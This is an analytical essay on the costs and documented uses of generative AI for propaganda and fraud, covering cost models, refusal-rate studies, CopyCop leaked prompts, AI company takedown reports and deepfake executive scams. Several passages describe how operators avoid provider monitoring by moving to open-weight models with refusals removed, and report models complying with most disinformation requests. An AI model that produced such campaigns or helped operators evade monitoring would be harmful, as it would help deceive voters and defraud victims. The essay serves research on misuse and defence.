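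Most of the uncertainty about the break-even point comes from *a*, the speed-up. When computing is cheap, costs fall roughly by a factor of *a* × *p*, and estimates of that factor from programmers differ widely. At Google, programmers accepted a quarter of the suggested code and became 6% more efficient overall. In a separate test, programmers using GitHub's Copilot finished a task 2.27 times as fast. If propagandists gained as little as Google's programmers, they would save about 6%, and if they gained as much as the Copilot users, about 56%. Programming is also a poor proxy for writing propaganda, and researchers have since measured a gain in output at a real operation, the website DCWeekly.

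### The same sum at late-2026 prices

Musser assumed that a post has about 40 tokens and that computing costs between 0.06 and 2.4 cents per draft. In November 2026, OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol and $40 for the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra, according to its *Flagship models* price list. At those prices, a 40-token post costs 0.04 cents with Sol and 0.16 cents with Astra. Small models cost far less. OpenAI charges 50 cents per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* page lists the Chinese developer's V4 Flash at 66 cents outside peak hours.

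The table applies the Sol price to the worked example and to a campaign of ten million posts.

| Method | Cost per post | Ten million posts |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes every post | 44 cents | $4.4 million |
| AI drafts at one cent each, a person reviews, half are usable | 19.6 cents | $1.96 million |
| GPT-6.2 Sol drafts, a person reviews, half are usable | 17.7 cents | $1.77 million |
| GPT-6.2 Sol drafts, nobody reviews | 0.04 cents | $4,000 |

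Computing became 25 times cheaper between the second row and the third, but the cost of a post fell by only two cents, because nearly all of that cost was already wages. These figures leave out the cost of the prompt and of any reasoning the model does before it answers. With 500 tokens of each, a draft from Astra would cost about 2.6 cents, still less than a third of what the reviewer costs.

The cost falls sharply only when an operator stops reviewing posts. In 2023, Musser thought most campaigns would not risk this unless they only wanted to distract people and did not care about the quality of each post. That view is probably weaker now, because better models produce fewer drafts that need correcting and an operator can have a second model check the drafts for another fraction of a cent. The remaining risk is an occasional absurd or revealing post, which the formula does not include.

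For longer text, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, compared a Chinese content service with two AI models. The service charged about $15 for an article of 500 to 800 words, so ten articles a day cost $4,500 a month. The same volume cost 30 cents with Google's Gemini and $9 with the open-weight model Llama 3 on a rented machine. This comparison overstates the saving because the service's price has to cover a writer and a profit, while the AI figures cover only computing. Ten minutes of human checking per article, at the midpoint of Musser's wage range, would add about $270 a month, which would still leave the total about 94% below the service's price.

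### Five seconds of video

Video is the exception to the rule that labour is the main cost of making fakes. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) assembled a test set of clips in which one person speaks to a camera, an audience or an interviewer, and recorded how much computing the fakes required. Making 1,626 silent five-second clips with three open-weight models took about 440 hours on Nvidia H200 processors, or roughly 16 minutes per clip. The clips defeated most of the detectors they tried.

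The cloud company Nebius listed an H200 at $5.40 an hour in late November 2026 (*AI Cloud pricing*). At that rate, the 440 hours would cost $2,376, or $1.46 per clip. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a higher market estimate of $6.88 an hour, or $1.86 per clip. Processor rents have been rising recently, and Nebius charged $4.50 an hour until October, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* (2026).

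The choice of model affects cost more than the choice of cloud provider. At Nebius' rate, a clip cost about $2.97 with Wan 2.2 (which took 33 minutes), $1.08 with HunyuanVideo 1.5 and 27 cents with LTX 2.3 (which took three minutes). LTX was the newest of the three and had the highest rating on a public leaderboard, but that rating may be for the full model, and the researchers ran a version distilled for speed.

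An H200 rents for almost exactly $5.47 an hour, the midpoint of Musser's wage range. Generating a five-second clip takes the processor 16 minutes, and a person can check it in one. If half the clips are usable, Musser's formula gives (9 cents for checking + $1.46 for computing)/0.5, or about $3.10 per usable clip, of which 94% is computing. Faster models therefore still make video cheaper, which is no longer true of text. A minute of silent footage, made from 12 such clips, would cost about $37 at the average speed and $9 with LTX. Sound, editing and keeping the speaker's face the same from clip to clip would cost extra.

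### Was production ever the bottleneck?

These savings matter only if the cost of content was holding deceivers back. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that it was not. False stories were already plentiful and free before generative AI, yet the average internet user saw few of them. A small group of very active users, often strong partisans or people who distrust institutions, consumed most of them. This group already had enough material, and other users were not looking for it. Because attention is limited, most additional posts will go unread.

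They don't think better quality would make much difference either, because most people rarely come across misinformation of any quality. Honest publishers can also use the same tools. Misleading content is so rare compared with reliable content that, by their estimate, AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to shift the balance in its favor.

The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *Political Disinformation and AI* (2023) that the difficulty lies in distribution. He points out that a propagandist needs fake accounts to publish the material and more to spread it, and that platforms have become better at finding them. Meta had just removed 7,704 Facebook accounts and 954 pages belonging to a single Chinese campaign. The savings are also modest for a government. Musser estimates from data Twitter released for late 2018 to 2021 that only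 Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had exceeded ten million posts. Even an operation on that scale would save only about $3 million.

A saving that a government would hardly notice can determine whether a smaller group takes part at all. In the worked example, 100,000 posts cost $44,000 to write by hand and $40 to generate with a model if nobody reviews them. Schneier expects cheaper tools to bring in more countries, and reports that officials from American cybersecurity agencies were expecting domestic groups to join in during the 2024 election. More groups may publish, but they will compete for the limited attention of the same readers.

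Cheap text can also reduce the cost of distribution, because propaganda accounts are harder to recognise when they post about other things too. Schneier describes "persona bots", a term from the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, which chat about an invented everyday life and only occasionally mention politics. A thousand such accounts posting ten times a day would need 3.65 million posts a year, which would cost $1.6 million to write by hand and about $1,500 to generate with GPT-6.2 Sol without review. The operator would still have to register the accounts and keep them from being blocked, so cheap text would remove only part of the distribution cost.

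The argument from demand also has a limited range. Simon, Altay and Mercier say that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that AI might do more harm elsewhere. They also say that alarm over misinformation could overshadow scams and non-consensual pornography. Demand doesn't limit either of these, because the victim of a cloned voice didn't seek the call. Their case is strongest against the prediction that large numbers of cheap posts will mislead the general public.

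### What refusals add to the price

Developers can try to raise the cost again by training models to refuse harmful requests. In Musser's formula, refusals lower *p*, the share of drafts that an operator can use. Williams and colleagues, most of them at the Alan Turing Institute, measured how often models refuse, using a set of prompts called DisElect. It has 2,200 requests that could serve a British election disinformation campaign, half about false voting rules and half about invented news of members of parliament (MPs). The requests cover four steps: a news article, the profile of a fake account, a post about the news and a reply to that post. The set also includes 50 harmless questions about elections.

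The researchers gave the prompts to 13 models released between 2019 and 2024 and did not try to overcome refusals. GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted the answers into compliance, refusal, soft refusal (the model answers but avoids what the user wanted) and incoherence. On 100 answers that people had also labelled, it was right about refusals 96% of the time and about the other classes 86% of the time.

Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro refused more than 10% of the requests in any part of the test. Across all 13 models, the refusal rate was 12.4% for the stories about MPs and 6.8% for the voting rules. Soft refusals were more common, but they are weak evidence of safety training. The five oldest models produced 83.5% of the soft and incoherent answers, so most soft refusals probably occurred because the model could not do the task.

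The three refusing models also turned down far more requests written as a right-wing persona than as a left-wing one. They refused more requests targeting women than men, and more targeting Labour MPs than Conservatives. Llama 2 and Gemma refused some of the harmless questions too. Gemini refused none of them, so a model can evidently decline some malicious requests and still be useful to an ordinary voter.

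Not all of this compliance is a failure of the safeguards. Most people who request the profile of a left-wing resident of some town have an innocent purpose, and a model asked to complain about a piece of news may have no way to detect that the news is false. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers and platforms look for patterns across many requests, which reveal more about a user's purpose than any single one. They do not claim that models should refuse every such prompt.

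They also tested whether the output could pass as human writing. In three experiments, 2,340 people in the UK read text from one of the models mixed with an equal amount of human writing, and judged whether each item was written by a human or an AI. With nine of the 13 models, participants took the AI text for human more than half the time. Llama 3 reached 62% and Gemini 59%, and on average both passed as human more often than the human-written items did. Guessing would give 50%, so with most models readers could not tell the AI text from human writing.

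The human writing may have been easy to match, since it came from another research team rather than practised propagandists or angry local residents. The models did worst where local knowledge mattered. In the experiment on a changed voting date in London, AI text passed as human 44% of the time on average, compared with 53% for left-wing posts about an MP.

Refusals at the rates Williams and colleagues found would barely change an operator's costs. In the worked example, where half the drafts are usable, a 12.4% refusal rate lowers *p* to 0.44 and raises the cost of a post from 19.6 to 22.4 cents. Even that figure overstates the cost, because a reviewer can discard a refusal at a glance. AI would cost more than writing by hand only if the model refused more than 55% of requests and every other model available to the operator did the same.

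### Pictures, video and voices

The models tested in DisElect are old by now, and later audits mostly measure somewhat different things. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 leading chatbots on ten false claims from the news in January 2026, and the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. That figure counts falsehoods repeated for any reason, including plain error, so it cannot be used as a refusal rate.

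*OpenAI's Sora* (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025), another NewsGuard audit, tested Sora 2 with requests for videos of 20 provably false claims, five of which had originated in Russian disinformation operations. Sora 2 produced realistic videos for 16 of the 20, or 80%. With so few prompts, the true rate could be from about 60% to 90%, but even 60% would leave *p* well above the break-even point for text. In an older test by the company Logically AI, which Williams and colleagues cite, three image generators accepted more than 85% of prompts for misleading political pictures about the United States, Britain and India.

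The DF26 researchers, Shykula and colleagues, met even less resistance. They requested 200 scenes from each of four commercial video generators, Wan 2.6, Veo 3.1, Grok Imagine and Kling 3.0, and the services rejected six of the 800 requests. The prompts described unnamed people talking in front of a webcam or in a studio, which gave the services little reason to refuse. The researchers did not submit their scenes of official statements to these services because the platform's terms restricted such scenes, so the test does not show whether the services would have generated them for someone who ignored the terms.

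A safeguard that screens requests can detect deception more easily in pictures and video than in posts, because a prompt for a named politician in handcuffs identifies the victim and describes the false event. Detection is much harder with voices. "I've had an accident, please call me back" is an ordinary sentence, and a clone of somebody's daughter saying it is deceptive because she never agreed to it. Neither the sentence nor the sound of her voice shows whether she agreed, so a voice service that wants to prevent such use has to check who is being cloned and whether they consented, which also slows sign-up for honest customers.

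### Monitoring, and the models nobody can monitor

A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor its use and close the accounts of customers who seem to be producing propaganda. Musser assumes that each closure costs the operator between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, or $6.84 on average. In the worked example, AI saves 23 cents per draft if 75% of drafts are usable. Closures would cancel that saving if the company caught the operator about once every 30 drafts. Musser's average detection rate is 4% per draft, or one in 25. Below a rate of one in 1,000, monitoring makes almost no difference to the operator's decision.

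All this assumes that the operator's only alternative is to write by hand. But the operator could also use an open-weight model, which doesn't require an account that a provider can close. Monitoring therefore can't cost the operator more than the commercial model's advantage over the open one, because beyond that point the operator switches.

In the worked example, a usable post costs 13.1 cents with a commercial model that produces 75% usable drafts and 14 cents with an open model that produces 70%. Monitoring can therefore add at most 0.9 cents per post, or about $93,000 over ten million posts. Musser's summary gives an average of $740,000 for this pair, but the paper's stated formula and inputs do not produce a figure that high. The $740,000 figure also conflicts with Musser's ceiling of under $250,000 when the open model is only 90% as good as the commercial one. Even $740,000 is only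 about a quarter of what the campaign saves by using AI.

Open models also appear to do this kind of writing about as well as commercial ones. Williams and colleagues found that the open-weight models Phi-2 and Mistral, small enough to run on a personal computer, passed as human about as often as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Musser estimates that an operator who spends $600 adapting an open model recovers the money after roughly 130,000 posts, compared with using an equally good commercial model whose provider detects misuse once in 1,000 drafts. Training a new model for $4.6 million would pay off only after about 410 million posts, so even governments have little reason to build their own for propaganda.

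Musser doubts that propagandists calculate costs this closely, and thinks many will use whatever is easiest. In spring 2023, networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message. Their operators had apparently chosen a monitored commercial service over an open model, and nobody had read the drafts before they went out.

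## Propaganda operations observed using generative AI

Language models sometimes add notes about their instructions to the text they write, and operators who don't read the text before publishing it leave the notes in. These notes are some of the best evidence researchers have. In one case, they helped researchers identify the day a propaganda site began using AI, so researchers could compare the site's output before and after.

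### DCWeekly before and after AI

DCWeekly.org posed as an American news site with invented journalists. In December 2023 the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation. The site helped to spread more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Members of the US Congress repeated one of them, that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. The operators used AI to produce the rest of the site's content. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, think this content served mainly to make the invented stories look like the work of a real newsroom.

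Wack and colleagues traced every article published before 20 September 2023 to another website, usually the American site The Gateway Pundit or the Russian state broadcaster RT. The operators had copied the text word for word and sometimes replaced the source's name with their own. Searches for snippets of articles published from 20 September onward found no matches. These articles still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as a story published elsewhere the same day, but the wording was new. One carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its views were not necessarily those of Fox News.

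The researchers had saved a nearly complete record of the site before its exposure, and they analysed the 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output was 2.4 times as high after the switch. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so they used the busier period before that drop as the baseline, which makes the estimate more cautious. They also ran a regression discontinuity analysis, which looks for a jump at the date of the switch. That test is less convincing here because the slow weeks immediately before the switch would make any jump look bigger.

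Copying an article takes less work than having a model rewrite it, so it isn't obvious why AI raised output. One possible reason is that the operators automated more than the writing. Leaked notes include scores for candidate articles (a Fox News piece about alleged abuses at the US tax agency got 75), so a model was probably helping to choose what to publish. AI also gave the operators more material to steal, because they could now translate Russian state media and add the desired slant to mainstream news. Before, they had needed articles that already had that slant.

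Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other things may have changed inside the operation at the same time. The 2.4 figure comes from a single site, and it does not measure output per worker because nobody outside the operation knows how many people worked on the site. It happens to be close to the 2.27 that Musser's cost model took from a test of programmers.

To measure the range of topics, Wack and colleagues had a statistical model divide each article among 28 topics and calculated the entropy of the result:

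$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{28}p_i\ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the article that belongs to topic $i$. An article on one topic scores 0, and an even split between two topics scores 0.69. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, roughly the change from a 92–8 split to an 84–16 split. Because the score measures how mixed individual articles are, a site that published one article purely about each of the 28 topics would score 0. The increase is therefore weaker evidence that the site broadened its coverage than Wack and colleagues suggest.

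The change of sources is better evidence. A separate classifier also detected much more content about guns and crime in October than in June, even after the researchers allowed for coverage of Israel and Ukraine. The operators may have chosen this shift deliberately, or it may only reflect the topics of the Fox News articles they used.

Wack and colleagues then showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. Twenty articles on one subject are a small sample, but GPT-3 apparently did about as well as the practised partisan writers who produced the older articles.

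### Storm-1516 and its instructions

The operators continued after the exposure and soon had several near-identical sites posing as newspapers from other American cities. Investigators now call the wider operation Storm-1516 and its network of websites CopyCop. The operators invent a story, often about Ukraine or an election, and pass it through social media accounts and cooperative outlets in places such as West Africa, Turkey, India and Egypt. The story then seems to have several sources by the time it reaches a site that looks like a local newspaper.

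Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, collected 2,646 French articles published between December 2024 and December 2025 on 84 of the network's sites. They found leaked instructions in 238 articles (9%) across 50 sites, though they used a language model to search for the leaks and nobody checked its results against a human reading. In 81 of these articles, the model that wrote the text adopted a persona, typically an expert with over 30 years of experience. Another 42 had stray English in the French text, and 115 included the model's comments on its own work.

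One article, about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, ended with a ten-point checklist of how the model had followed its instructions. The instructions were to rewrite a source article in French, changing the wording but keeping the substance, and to leave out any mention of other media. The model was also instructed to condemn President Macron, Zelensky and the Ukrainian military leadership, portray Putin favorably, and stress France's economic problems if the source mentioned them. The source did not mention them, but according to the checklist, the model added some economic criticism anyway. Another article in the collection blames Macron's government for worsening an economic crisis by ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles.

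Taken together, the articles fit these instructions. Icard and colleagues compared them with 2,385 articles on similar subjects from mainstream French newspapers. Quotations appeared in 11% of the propaganda sentences and 32% of the newspaper sentences, and the propaganda was vaguer and more negative. The comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from that of propaganda, because the newspaper articles were neither AI-generated nor propaganda. The checklist is stronger evidence because it records what the operators wanted.

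The operators' choice of model is less certain. Insikt Group, a team at the security company Recorded Future, attributed the articles to versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 that the operators ran themselves, with the refusals removed. Icard and colleagues tested this with a method that relies on models changing AI text less than human text when they rewrite it. All three suspected Llama models changed the propaganda less than the newspaper articles. So did two Mistral models that nobody had suspected, one of which showed the largest difference. The test therefore supports Insikt's attribution but does not establish that the model was Llama. If Insikt is right, an operation that used OpenAI's model in 2023 has since moved to software that no AI company can monitor.

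### Operations on the AI companies' own services

An AI company can read the instructions that an operator gives its models, while outside researchers see those instructions only when they leak. The company may also notice an operation before a social media platform does. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by WDBO that "we may see it on Claude while the operation is still being built." However, a company can see only how operators use its own models.

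OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that very likely belonged to people in Russia. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian, hid their location and asked for English text with no trace of a Russian author. Most of the results were short posts for X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. Some appeared under the institute's name and others under the names of apparently ordinary users. The operators also had ChatGPT write replies to real Substack authors, often with a request to follow the institute.

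OpenAI checked 36 articles attributed to experts on the institute's website, which ChatGPT did not write, and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. A Migration Policy Institute article co-written by Kate Hooper appeared under the name and photograph of Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry. The site listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts, and some of the researchers it named said that the affiliation was false, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*. The site also published its own "sovereignty index", which favored Russia, and polemical reports on countries such as France and Germany. One report referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, the German nickname for that government, so the text was probably machine-translated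 from Russian or a related language.

Typical posts got few views and the institute's accounts had few subscribers, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI also found signs that a handful of real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences, but could not establish whether they knew that Russians were involved. The institute relied mostly on plagiarism to appear authoritative and used AI for advertising, but the AI-written posts led OpenAI to the rest of the operation.

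OpenAI and Anthropic rate the reach of propaganda operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for activity that stays on one platform, to 6. Category 3 covers operations on several platforms with signs of a real audience, and category 4 covers those whose material mainstream media have picked up. The table gives the companies' own ratings for some of the operations they reported in 2026.

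| Operation | Main use of the company's model | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese campaigns about American data centres and tariffs | Comments and cartoons | 1 |
| Commercial platform aimed at Malaysian voters | Software for about 1,000 fake accounts, rewritten news | 2 |
| International Burke Institute | Promotional posts | 3, low end |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Headlines, stories, prompts for images | 3 |
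| Content for Rybar, a Russian network | Posts, comments, translations | 3, top end |
| Defence of an alleged Russian cult leader held in Argentina | Articles and comments | 4, low end |
| "Dr Manuel Godsin" in African news outlets | Opinion articles | 4, low end |

Operations that produced more AI text did not always receive higher ratings. In Bangladesh, one person ran 29 accounts on Anthropic's model Claude and generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories for video channels. The person wrote that "no one knows the news is fake", but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports no evidence of a wider audience. Only 53 online articles carried Godsin's byline. He claimed a doctorate from the University of Bergen, whose library has no trace of him, and his photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg. The operation's Facebook pages had little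 success (the largest had about 3,000 followers), but news sites in several African countries published the articles. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) bases the operation's higher rating on those placements.

The same report describes an operator working for Rybar who asked ChatGPT for seven posts in one prompt. Six different accounts on X published six of them. The most successful post got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 from an account with 827. The wording varied a little between posts, so this was not a controlled experiment, but an account's existing audience clearly mattered far more than the model's contribution.

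State broadcasters already have an audience. Anthropic found that people working for Russian state media used Claude as an editor, to write articles for Sputnik's channels in Moldova, Latin America and Africa and captions for RT. At least one piece went on air. Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' total output came from Claude. The published material it matched to Claude's output included a Telegram post with only about 2,000 views.

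In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* gave one Russian and one Iranian operation ratings of 4 and 5, the highest so far. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) calls them the first high-impact campaigns that OpenAI has reported. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) adds that the campaigns that placed stories in established news outlets seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

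AI was again only part of the work. The Russians had set up a Social Research Center in Latin America and hired local people, who apparently did honest research without knowing whom they worked for. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), these local researchers, rather than AI, wrote much of what the center published. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, but mostly to write reports to their superiors.

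Investigators can learn a lot about an operation from such reports, including about work done without the company's model. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for a plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Other reports described 300 operators in one province and experiments with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI learned of this activity only through requests for help with the reports.

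Operators claimed little success in reports to their bosses, even though they had reason to exaggerate. One report recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (less than 0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI searched for the campaign against Takaichi and found YouTube videos with no more than four views. Platforms had already removed many of the accounts, so OpenAI may have missed more successful posts.

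The companies' own judgements also call for some caution. OpenAI first put a Russian operation called Stop News in category 3 because British websites seemed to have formed partnerships with it. OpenAI (2025) revised the rating after French government investigators and others showed that the operators had probably exploited flaws in those websites to add content without permission. OpenAI also has a stake in some of the subjects it reports on. It needs data centres, and its report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers fake Americans who complained that data centres raise electricity bills. OpenAI does acknowledge in the report that the posts built on existing public concerns and got almost no response.

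### Operation Overload and GoLaxy

Outside investigators cannot see prompts, but they can follow an operation whichever model it uses. Reset Tech, a London non-profit, and the Finnish company Check First have tracked Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that imitates news organisations and sends its fakes to journalists and fact-checkers. Briefly's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* gives their count as 230 different items between July 2023 and June 2024, and RSN's article of the same title gives 587 for the eight months to May 2025, most of them made with AI. Average monthly output therefore rose from about 19 items to about 73.

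The investigators attribute the rise in content to free consumer AI tools, which let the operators turn one story into several items. That is plausible, but there is no known date for the switch to these tools, unlike at DCWeekly. Part of the rise could also come from a larger budget or from investigators who had learned where to look. CheckFirst's *Webinar "Operation Overload"* announced records for the number of targets and for impersonation as well as for content, so the whole campaign was growing, and faster production alone would not explain why it contacted more newsrooms.

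Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, reviewed Overload, CopyCop and several other operations in *Cheap Tricks*. It concluded that AI had made them faster and larger while the quality of their content stayed low. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, thinks AI can also raise quality. Both could be right, because the tools have improved and many operators put little effort into using them. DiResta still considers it an open question whether the campaigns change public opinion. These counts can't settle it, because they record what operators published and, at best, how many people saw it.

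Leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy describe a more ambitious use of AI. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University made them public in August 2025. According to the documents, the company's system collects a person's posts, profiles their opinions and has a language model write messages to suit them. The files included data on 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy disputed the account. Such documents are good evidence of what a company was trying to build but weaker evidence of what it achieved, because plans and sales material tend to exaggerate what a product can do. For comparison, the Turkish seller of the Malaysian platform in the table advertised it as "military-grade", but Anthropic found no sign that the platform's material had reached a genuine community.

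### Propaganda that does not hide its AI

Exposed operations give a lopsided picture because investigators look for deception. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) instead draws on 64 hours of interviews with 72 people who work with political content. The interviews took place around the 2024 elections in Taiwan and India. The Taiwanese interviewees were people who track and counter manipulation, such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. In India, the researchers also interviewed people who make the content, including influencers, political consultants and advertisers.

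Fact-checkers and journalists in both places had expected a wave of deceptive deepfakes but saw relatively few. Indian creators mostly made AI content that was flattering, openly artificial or both. They depicted Prime Minister Modi with religious imagery, put him into a video of a dancing rapper and inserted two opposition leaders into a Bollywood scene about failure. Candidates also authorised clones of their own voices for holiday greetings or speeches in other languages. Such clones can mislead voters who do not know that AI is involved, even though the candidate approved every word.

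The political consultant Ritwick Shrivastav said his team had deliberately made an AI image of a candidate look like a cartoon. The audience did not care whether the picture was real, and the message got across. Obvious fakes were also safer for the people who made them. One influencer had become more careful after an arrest, and the owner of a marketing firm said he would lose his clients if he got a reputation for shady work.

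These creators sometimes used AI to hide that their posts were coordinated. One influencer explained that people notice a paid campaign when its captions are all alike, and that ChatGPT varies them more than a hired writer does. In Taiwan, varied AI posts of this kind spread after the government mistranslated an alert about a satellite as a missile warning. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, compared such floods of posts to an attack that overloads a website, because they crowd out other discussion whether or not the individual posts are false. Mainland operators also used to make mistakes when they converted their text to the characters used in Taiwan. These mistakes were a favourite clue for Taiwanese investigators, but AI helps the operators avoid them.

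Daepp and colleagues conclude that deception was neither the main purpose of AI propaganda nor its main effect. The claim about purpose is convincing for the Indian creators, though people who agree to an interview may prefer to talk about their more respectable work. These creators also had names and businesses to protect, whereas anonymous troll groups and foreign governments have much less to lose from being caught. In Taiwan, the researchers learned about those groups and governments only from the people trying to stop them.

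## Documented cases of fraud, impersonation and sexual images

Fraud investigators can usually find out who paid, how much and into which account, but they have more trouble showing that a generative model produced the voice or face that persuaded the victim.

### The Arup video call

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of the British engineering firm Arup received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in the UK, about a secret transaction. The employee joined a video conference with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues, and over a week he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts. The transfers totalled HK$200 million (US$25.6 million), according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. Fortune (2024) reported that he had been suspicious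 at first but put his doubts aside.

Everyone else on the call was fake, and the meeting was a recording, so the finance chief on screen could not have answered questions. He gave his instructions and left in a hurry. Police told reporters that the fraudsters had made the recording from YouTube footage of the executives, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). A police inspector quoted by The Standard explained that subordinates tend not to interrupt their bosses. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator, adds that the fraudsters sent further payment instructions by instant message. The deepfake was therefore only a small part of a fraud that lasted a week.

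Business Insider reported that the employee discovered the fraud when he contacted headquarters. Arup later confirmed in a statement quoted by Computing that "fake voices and images were used". The evidence that the fraudsters used AI is good, because the police and the company agree and there are few other ways to show a particular executive talking. The fraudsters could have dubbed a mimic's voice over old footage, but the lips would not have matched the words.

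### Imitated executives

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men over a scheme that allegedly took about $129 million from companies. Police in Spain and the UK had arrested them between June and September, and no court has yet tested the allegations. According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), the group targeted thousands of companies, often their accounting departments. An employee got an email in the chief executive's name about a confidential deal. The group then used AI to mimic the chief executive's voice, and sometimes face, on a phone or video call. The fake chief executive referred the employee to a fake outside lawyer, who gave instructions for the payment.

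*Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one of these emails, which reached a New York investment bank through an electronic signature service with a nondisclosure agreement attached. The group generally used the names of real lawyers at very large firms, so an employee who looked one up would probably find them. One defendant allegedly kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", which included the reply "not yet" for employees who asked whether any colleague had also signed the agreement.

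Prosecutors have described six victims, whose losses ranged from $2.7 million (a bank in Rhode Island) to $11.6 million (a British financial technology company). Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) puts their combined losses at $31.9 million, about a quarter of the alleged total. The prosecutors' announcement does not identify the software or explain how the imitation worked, so the only public evidence so far that AI was used is their allegation.

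The evidence is weaker still for a fraud at Fideuram, a private bank owned by Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo. TechSpot's *Scammers used an AI voice clone and a fake WhatsApp message* reports, based on unnamed sources, that fraudsters moved €95 million out of the bank. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam*, adds that the bank's chairman believed he was talking to a lawyer.

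### A relative in hospital

Calls about a relative in trouble involve much smaller sums and are usually investigated less thoroughly. *When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026), an Indian newspaper column, recounts a case from Kolkata that became public in August. A 67-year-old man took a call from someone who sounded exactly like Ajoy, an acquaintance. The caller said a relative was in a private hospital and urgently needed money. Within an hour the man had sent 95,990 rupees, roughly $1,000. He then contacted the real Ajoy, who had not called him.

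Seth presents this as voice cloning, which is plausible but not established. The only evidence is that the voice sounded right to the victim. He was frightened and had no reason to expect an impostor, so a human mimic might have convinced him too.

### Investment adverts

On 26 February 2026, the Bank of Italy warned of fake images, videos and articles that showed its governor, Fabio Panetta, on well-known television programmes, sometimes endorsing investments. The bank said the fakes were probably meant to defraud the public, and it filed a complaint with the judicial authorities, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1429*. OECD's *Deepfake Videos Impersonate Bank of Italy Governor for Fraud* (2024) covers similar videos from July 2024, and OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Scam Targets Greek Central Bank Governor* (2026) describes fakes of Yannis Stournaras, governor of the Bank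 of Greece.

These fakes come to light easily because the person they depict can disown them. The Bank of Italy attributed only some of the material to deepfake techniques, which makes sense, since anyone can write a bogus news article without AI. It is much harder to find out who lost money. The Italian record includes no victims or sums lost. In Hong Kong, police knew of 21 fake videos of officials and celebrities by the end of May 2024, but had received no report of anyone losing money as a direct result. The videos may have failed, or victims who clicked on an advert and lost their savings after weeks of talking to a "broker" may not have mentioned the video to the police.

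### Romance scams and fake lawyers

AI was certainly used in two scams that OpenAI found on its own service and described in February 2026. Both very likely operated from Cambodia. The first targeted young Indonesian men with paid social media adverts for a fake dating and escort service, Klub Romantis. ChatGPT wrote the adverts, which led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The conversation then moved to the messaging app Telegram, where human staff took part with ChatGPT's help.

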